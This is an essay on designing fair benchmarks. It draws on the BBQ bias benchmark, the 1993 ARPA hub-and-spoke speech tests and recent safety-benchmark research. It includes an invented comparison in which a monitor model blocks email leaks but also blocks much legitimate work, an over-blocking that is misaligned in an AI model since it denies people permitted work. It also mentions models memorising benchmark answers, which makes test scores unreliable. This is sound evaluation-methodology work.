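BBQ is a good benchmark to test because developers often report accuracy on it as their only measure of bias when they release a commercial model. In an example based on its questions, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The choices are Maria, John and "not answerable", which is correct. A model may choose John because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. BBQ also contains contrast questions, in which the passage does provide the answer.

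Suppose a developer wants to know which of two methods makes a model less biased. One trains the model to avoid stereotypes, and the other tells it to reason step by step before answering. The developer could test BBQ like this:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Compare BBQ's ranking of models with those of other benchmarks | Carried out by Desai and colleagues |
| Compare its rankings for different demographic groups | Carried out by Desai and colleagues |
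| Make the passages harder to reason about | Proposal |
| Replace the people with members of invented groups | Proposal |
| Write new questions, and remove passages from old ones | Proposal |
| Change the score or the answer format | Proposal |

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's gender ranking was more similar to its race ranking than to the rankings from other gender-bias benchmarks. This suggests that BBQ's form affects the result more than the kind of bias it tests does.

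The developer could vary the difficulty by adding irrelevant facts to each passage while keeping the people and the question the same. If the reasoning method's lead grows as the passages get longer, and the share of wrong answers that follow the stereotype stays the same, the method's advantage comes largely from better reasoning.

Using accuracy on BBQ as a measure of bias assumes that mistakes come from stereotypes. It is easier to build data that break this assumption. If Maria and John are replaced with members of two invented peoples, there is no stereotype to follow, so any remaining mistakes have another cause. Training against stereotypes should then make little difference. If it raises accuracy on these questions as much as on the original ones, it has probably taught the model something else, such as choosing "not answerable" more often. The contrast questions would help to expose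 that habit, because it produces wrong answers on them.

New questions, written after the model's training ended, would show whether both methods keep their advantage on unfamiliar data. The developer could also adapt the test with silenced numbers by deleting the passages from the contrast questions, which would make "Not answerable" the right choice. If a model still picks the published answer more often than it does for comparable new questions, it has probably learned that answer from the benchmark.

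Changing the score is the cheapest step, because the developer can reuse the same answers. Suppose the two methods give these results on 100 questions for which "not answerable" is correct:

| | Correct | Wrong, follows the stereotype | Wrong, goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against stereotypes | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning step by step | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Accuracy ranks the reasoning method first. But both methods give 10 wrong answers that follow the stereotype, and the training method also gives 10 that go against it, while the reasoning method gives none. Subtracting the second number from the first would give a bias score of 0 for the training method and 10 for the reasoning method, which would reverse the ranking. The developer could say that step-by-step reasoning produces more correct answers, but not that it makes the model less biased.

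## Designing a benchmark that lets other methods show their strengths

Benchmark designers can build such comparisons into the rules by requiring a contrast condition, which repeats a test with one feature switched off or held fixed. ARPA's speech researchers did this in November 1993, when they introduced the "hub and spoke" evaluation.

### One compulsory test and nine optional ones

Every group had to take the hub test, which used sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* read aloud in good conditions. Each of the nine spokes added a complication, such as noise or a foreign accent, and groups entered only the ones that interested them. Kubala and colleagues, who designed the evaluation, describe the spokes as a sandbox where researchers could try out a new problem before the rest of the field agreed that it mattered. Eleven groups took part, and six of the twelve designers worked at laboratories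 that entered.

The hub had two versions, one with a vocabulary of 64,000 words and one with 5,000 words for groups whose systems could not yet handle more. Each group had to enter at least one of them under a strict contrast condition. In the larger version, groups could train their models of speech sounds on about 62 hours of speech, either from 284 speakers who had read 100 to 150 sentences each or from 37 speakers who had read at least 600 each. They all had to use the same language model, built from about 35 million words of the newspaper, and to treat every sentence as if it came from a new speaker. Differences in word error rate therefore came mainly from how well each system modelled the sound.

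An optional primary condition lifted these restrictions, so groups could use any training data and any language model, and their systems could learn from sentences they had already recognised. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues report in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* that, among the groups ARPA funded, CMU had the lowest error rate on the larger hub under the contrast condition, but BBN had the lowest under the primary condition.

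On the smaller hub, the error rate of a Cambridge University system fell from 8.7% to 4.9% when the restrictions were lifted. This comparison is less precise than those in the spokes and doesn't show what helped, because the training data, language model and adaptation could all change at once.

### Ten unknown microphones

Spoke 5 tested whether a recogniser could cope with a microphone it knew nothing about. Ten speakers each used a different one, including lapel microphones, a speakerphone and a cordless telephone. A standard high-quality microphone recorded them at the same time, so the researchers had two versions of exactly the same speech. Entrants used a compensation algorithm that tried to correct for the unfamiliar sound, and they ran their recogniser with and without it. CMU's results were:

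| | Unknown microphone | Standard microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation on | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Compensation off | 20.9% | About 9.7% |

Four comparisons come out of this table:

| Comparison | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both microphones, compensation off | How much the unknown microphone hurts | About 11 points |
| Unknown microphone, compensation on and off | How much the compensation helps | 5.8 points |
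| Unknown microphone with compensation, standard microphone without | How much of the damage remains | About 5 points |
| Standard microphone, compensation on and off | Whether the compensation does harm where nobody needs it | Practically none |

The compensation therefore removed about half of the errors that the unfamiliar microphones had added, with no noticeable side effect. A leaderboard would have shown only the 15.1%. The standard microphone results also indicate that the algorithm specifically compensates for unfamiliar microphones. If it had improved the recogniser in general, it would have reduced errors on the standard microphone by a similar proportion.

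The only other entrant, SRI International, had slightly lower error rates than CMU. But its recogniser was already ahead on the standard microphone, where it got only 6.6% of words wrong. On the unknown microphones, SRI's compensation removed 24.2% of the errors and CMU's removed 27.8%. SRI ranks first by final error and CMU by improvement, though with 200 sentences the difference in improvement may be chance.

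Kubala and colleagues had warned against such comparisons. On the spokes, each group chose its own language model and other settings for the primary condition, so a reader could easily mistake a better language model for a better way of handling microphones. They considered only the strict contrast conditions of the two hubs fair for comparing systems, and advised comparing a system only with itself on the spokes.

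### Few entrants and small tests

Most spokes attracted very little competition:

| Spoke | Complication | Entrants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapting the language model to the article being read | 1 |
| 2 | A different newspaper | 0 |
| 3 | Non-native speakers | 1 |
| 4 | Adapting to a speaker over 100 sentences | 2 |
| 5 | Unknown microphones | 2 |
| 6 | Two known alternative microphones | 3 |
| 7 | Noisy rooms | 1 |
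| 8 | Music or talk radio in the background | 1 |
| 9 | Journalists dictating spontaneously | 1 |

Spoke 2, the test of domain independence, would have shown whether systems depended too much on the *Wall Street Journal*. Entrants had to recognise sentences from the *San Jose Mercury* without having trained on that paper. It might have been the most informative test, because recognisers relied so much on predictable newspaper text.

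A spoke with a single entrant still produced a useful result, because the contrast condition provided a baseline. On Spoke 3, BBN's recogniser got 32.0% of non-native speakers' words wrong before adaptation and 14.5% after adapting to 40 sentences from each speaker. But without other entrants, nobody could tell whether another way of adapting would have done better.

The hubs' weakness was their small size. Each used only 200 sentences, from ten speakers. On the larger hub, three speakers talked at 165 to 175 words a minute, compared with 115 to 145 for the other seven, and every system had unusual trouble with them. Many differences between systems were too small to be statistically significant, and Pallett and colleagues concluded that larger test sets would have been more informative. The organisers were also changing the evaluation two months before it began, and they distributed the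 training data late. Kubala and colleagues admit that some groups did not fully understand the rules, and that this led to a few anomalous results.

### Later rounds and new methods

ARPA repeated the hub and spoke tests in November 1994. The test disc for that round (ARPA, 1995) included texts for training a language model for Spoke 2. If Spoke 2 was still the same test as before, these texts would have made it easier to enter.

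By 1995 some of the optional problems had become part of a compulsory one. Gauvain, Lamel and colleagues (1996) note that the new Hub 3, unlike previous evaluations, had background noise and unknown microphones. Another test that year, Hub 4, used a radio programme. Earlier tests had assumed that the recording was already cut into sentences, that there was silence before and after each one, that the speaker and surroundings stayed the same throughout it, and that people were reading from a script. Jain, Siegler and colleagues, in *Recognition of Continuous Broadcast News with Multiple Unknown Speakers and Environments*, point out that radio speech often breaks all four assumptions. ARPA's (1996) specification for the following year's Hub 4 deliberately mixed read and spontaneous speech, from studios and from the field.

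Methods for adapting a recogniser probably gained most from these changes, because they could do little to improve results on a test with matched speakers and microphones. Leggetter and Woodland (1995) describe one such method, which adjusts a recogniser's sound models with a small number of shared transformations and so needs only a little speech from a new person. They present it for speech that is available all at once or arrives gradually, in either case with or without correct transcripts. The 1993 rules had defined several of these combinations as separate test conditions. This overlap suggests that the rules had some influence, but people were working on adaptation before the spokes existed.

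The evidence is weaker for entirely different recognisers. In 1993, two systems based on neural networks, one from Cambridge and one from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, entered only the smaller hub. They got 13.5% and 17.7% of words wrong, compared with 8.7% for the best system. Hochberg, Renals and colleagues (1994) report that the Cambridge group then improved its system, called Abbot, by combining several networks and better modelling the length of speech sounds, and extended it to larger vocabularies. The smaller hub let these systems take part before they could handle the larger one, but it did not favour their strengths.

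Weinstein (1994), who edited the proceedings that published the first results, wrote that the evaluation had successfully balanced common tests with diverse research goals. He wrote this within months of the first round, before anyone could know whether any neglected method would benefit.

### A procedure for a safety benchmark

A safety benchmark could use the same ideas on a smaller scale:

1. Write down the claim that the benchmark is supposed to support, including who will use the method and for what.
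2. List the rival methods, including simple ones and ones from other research traditions. Ask an advocate of each method where it should do best, and allow each advocate to propose one optional test.
3. Choose two domain sizes. One should be small enough to show why a method fails, and the other should be closer to real use.
4. Choose two access levels that real users have.
5. Choose two scorers that reflect different views of success, and apply both to the same outputs.
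6. Require every entrant to repeat one test with the method's main feature switched off or replaced by something neutral.
7. Before anyone sees a result, decide which combination of choices matters most, how large a lead has to be to count, and what to do about failed runs and disputed labels.

Steps 3 to 5 produce eight combinations of settings. Testing all eight can reveal cases where the ranking of methods reverses only when two settings change together. Testing a setting at two levels doesn't show where between them the ranking changes, so a designer who finds a reversal may want to add a third level in between.

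A second scoring method matters partly because developers adapt to the first. In the air-travel tests of 1993, ARPA stopped counting wrong answers twice as heavily as unanswered queries. According to Pallett and colleagues, most developers seem to have changed their strategy in response, and their systems rarely declined to answer. The systems' confidence in their answers had not increased. Reporting both scores would have made the change in strategy visible in the results.

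The 1993 evaluation also shows why a benchmark needs a rule for handling disputes. The organisers allowed groups to challenge the official transcripts after a preliminary scoring. Six groups questioned the transcripts of 151 sentences, and NIST revised 83 of them. Most revisions concerned words with more than one acceptable spelling or interpretation. A group has more reason to report mistakes that lower its own score, so a fair rule would apply each correction to every group's score and check a random sample of transcripts that nobody had questioned.

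### An invented example with three methods

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A company has an AI assistant that reads and sends email, and wants to stop it from sending confidential files to outsiders. It compares three methods: a carefully written system prompt, a monitor (a second model that checks each outgoing message and can block it), and retraining the assistant on examples of good and bad behaviour.

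The small domain has 20 kinds of request and the large one has 400. At the lower access level, the methods can use only the company's written policy, so the retraining team has to invent its own examples. At the higher level, the methods also get 1,000 labelled examples from old emails. One scorer counts the tests in which no confidential file gets out, and the other also requires the assistant to finish its work.

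The company runs 1,000 tests for each method in each setting. If two methods both succeed in a proportion p of n tests, chance alone will usually keep the difference between them below

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 1,000, this is 3.8 percentage points. The company therefore decides in advance to treat any lead of less than 4 points as a tie. (The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when 1,000 tests cover only 20 kinds of request.)

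| Domain | Access | Scorer | Prompt | Monitor | Retraining | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Policy | No leak | 84% | 95% | 88% | Monitor |
| Small | Policy | No leak, work done | 80% | 74% | 79% | Prompt and retraining tie |
| Small | Policy and examples | No leak | 86% | 96% | 97% | Monitor and retraining tie |
| Small | Policy and examples | No leak, work done | 82% | 81% | 93% | Retraining |
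| Large | Policy | No leak | 78% | 92% | 75% | Monitor |
| Large | Policy | No leak, work done | 74% | 69% | 66% | Prompt |
| Large | Policy and examples | No leak | 80% | 93% | 84% | Monitor |
| Large | Policy and examples | No leak, work done | 76% | 78% | 79% | All three tie |

Each method has the highest score on its own in at least one version of the benchmark. Retraining would lead by 11 points if the benchmark used only the small domain, the examples and the stricter scorer. With the same scorer but the large domain and no examples, it scores 8 points below the prompt. In the large domain without examples, the monitor beats the prompt by 14 points under one scorer and loses by 5 under the other, although both scores come from the same emails. The monitor stops many leaks but also blocks a lot of legitimate work.

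The contrast condition adds something that none of the eight cells can show. The company runs it in the large domain with examples, where the assistant has a no-leak score of 70% without any of the methods:

| Method | Score | Contrast | Score with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 80% | Neutral text of the same length | 71% |
| Monitor | 93% | The monitor checks spelling instead | 71% |
| Retraining | 84% | The training examples are ordinary office tasks | 81% |

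Retraining on ordinary office tasks raises the score almost as much as retraining on leaks. Perhaps the assistant became better at following instructions. The company can say that its retrained assistant leaks less, but has little evidence that the examples of leaks were the reason.

### What the company may claim

Before the tests, the company named the last row of the main table as the most important, because its real assistant will handle varied requests, has examples to learn from and must get its work done. The company's main conclusion must therefore be that no method was clearly better for the planned use.

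The benchmark's write-up may add that the monitor prevented more leaks than the prompt in all four settings, and that the prompt did better when requests were varied, no examples were available and unfinished work counted as failure. It should not say that monitoring is the best safeguard for AI agents, or present the row where retraining won by 11 points as the result. Comparing three pairs of methods in eight cells gives 24 comparisons, and about one would exceed the margin by chance even if the methods were equally good.

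### Current guidance on safety benchmarks

The most extensive recent advice comes from Yu and colleagues. They collected 210 benchmarks on preventing or reducing harm from AI and coded each one by hand for the risks it covers, how it quantifies them, and how its scores relate to the real world. They caution that the counts show trends and are not exact.

| Property | Benchmarks out of 210 |
|---|---|
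| Uses fixed data prepared in advance | 186 |
| Tests only known risks defined beforehand | 170 |
| Uses mainly or only a pass/fail rate | 166 |
| Tests single messages in isolation | 143 |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 |
| Distinguishes degrees of severity | 36 |
| Justifies those degrees in a principled way | 14 |

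Of the 40 benchmarks that go beyond known risks, 33 look for new forms of problems that researchers already expect, for example by automatically varying attacks. Five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests, such as models failing on unfamiliar data. Only two look for risks nobody has foreseen.

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for benchmark designers. Three concern coverage. Designers should list the risks they exclude, search for new ones, and treat familiar machine-learning failures as safety problems. Another three concern risk. Designers should relate failure rates to how often people make each kind of request, justify their severity scales, and quantify uncertainty. Finally, designers should define each harm and say whose values the definition reflects, record the exact versions of models, prompts and judges,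 base test cases on real use, and revise the benchmark with the people it affects.

To relate failures to real use, they propose

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, using published refusal rates and a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column follows from their formula:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million |
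|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

(The paper prints about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which does not follow from the formula.) The model looks weakest on violence by refusal rate, but sexual content accounts for far more of the requests that get through. The two scores would therefore favour different safety methods. The calculation also needs a severity scale, because one useful answer to a terrorist may matter more than thousands of explicit stories.

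Weighting by exposure can also mislead anyone who is comparing methods. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of conversations about mental health with American teenagers. For suicide attempts that led to injury, they report:

| Model | Answers below "good" | Estimated platform share | Relative burden of potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.5% | 59% | 14 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.7% | 10% | 7 |
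| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% | 3% | 1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate answers equally often, but the estimated burden is 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. Gemini had the lowest failure rate but seven times Claude's burden. Yu and colleagues present the burden as a tool for setting priorities, and it is a sensible guide to which product most needs attention. It would be a biased measure of which company's safety training works best, because a developer's score would improve if fewer people used its product.

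None of the ten recommendations includes a contrast condition or tests that suit rival methods. Yu and colleagues mainly ask whether a score is related to real-world harm, while the hub and spoke design is meant to identify what caused a difference in scores. A benchmark needs to do both, because even a perfectly controlled comparison of two methods is of little use if the score is unrelated to harm, and a realistic score doesn't show whether a method or a better underlying model produced it.

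### Costs

The invented example needs 12 sets of runs (three methods, two domains and two access levels) and three more for the contrast condition. At 1,000 tests per set, that makes 15,000 tests, compared with 3,000 for a benchmark with a single cell. This costs little for short chatbot answers, but much more for agents that may work for hours on each task. Designers can save money by running the contrast only in the most important setting, as the company did, and by applying both scorers to the same outputs. Cutting the tests per cell is a worse way to save, because going from 1,000 to 200 would raise the margin for chance from 3.8 to 8.5 points. Seven of the 16 differences that count in the main table would then become ties, and the prompt would no longer be the sole winner anywhere.

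A tie in the main condition would also attract less attention than "Retraining wins by 11 points", and a laboratory may prefer a benchmark that gives it a number to advertise. Designers can still publish a single headline figure if they choose its cell in advance and report the other seven beside it.

Changing a test makes it harder to measure progress. In 1993 speech recognisers were tested on newspaper articles read aloud, and two years later on radio programmes, so the error rates from the two years are not comparable. Yu and colleagues' advice creates the same tension, since they want designers to lock every version of a test but also to keep revising it. Later speech evaluations used a reasonable compromise. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, describe one test set drawn from the same period as the previous year's test and another from more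 recent broadcasts. The first allowed a comparison with the year before, while the second was harder to prepare for. A safety benchmark could keep some of its cells unchanged for several years and replace the others.

Optional tests may attract no entrants, as happened with Spoke 2. Groups have little reason to enter a test that might expose a weakness, and a new problem may take months of preparation. An organiser could require each entrant to take one optional test that a rival proposed, or run a public baseline on every optional test so that the first entrant has a score to beat. Safety researchers can often run all the methods themselves, if the developers share their code and get a chance to check the settings.
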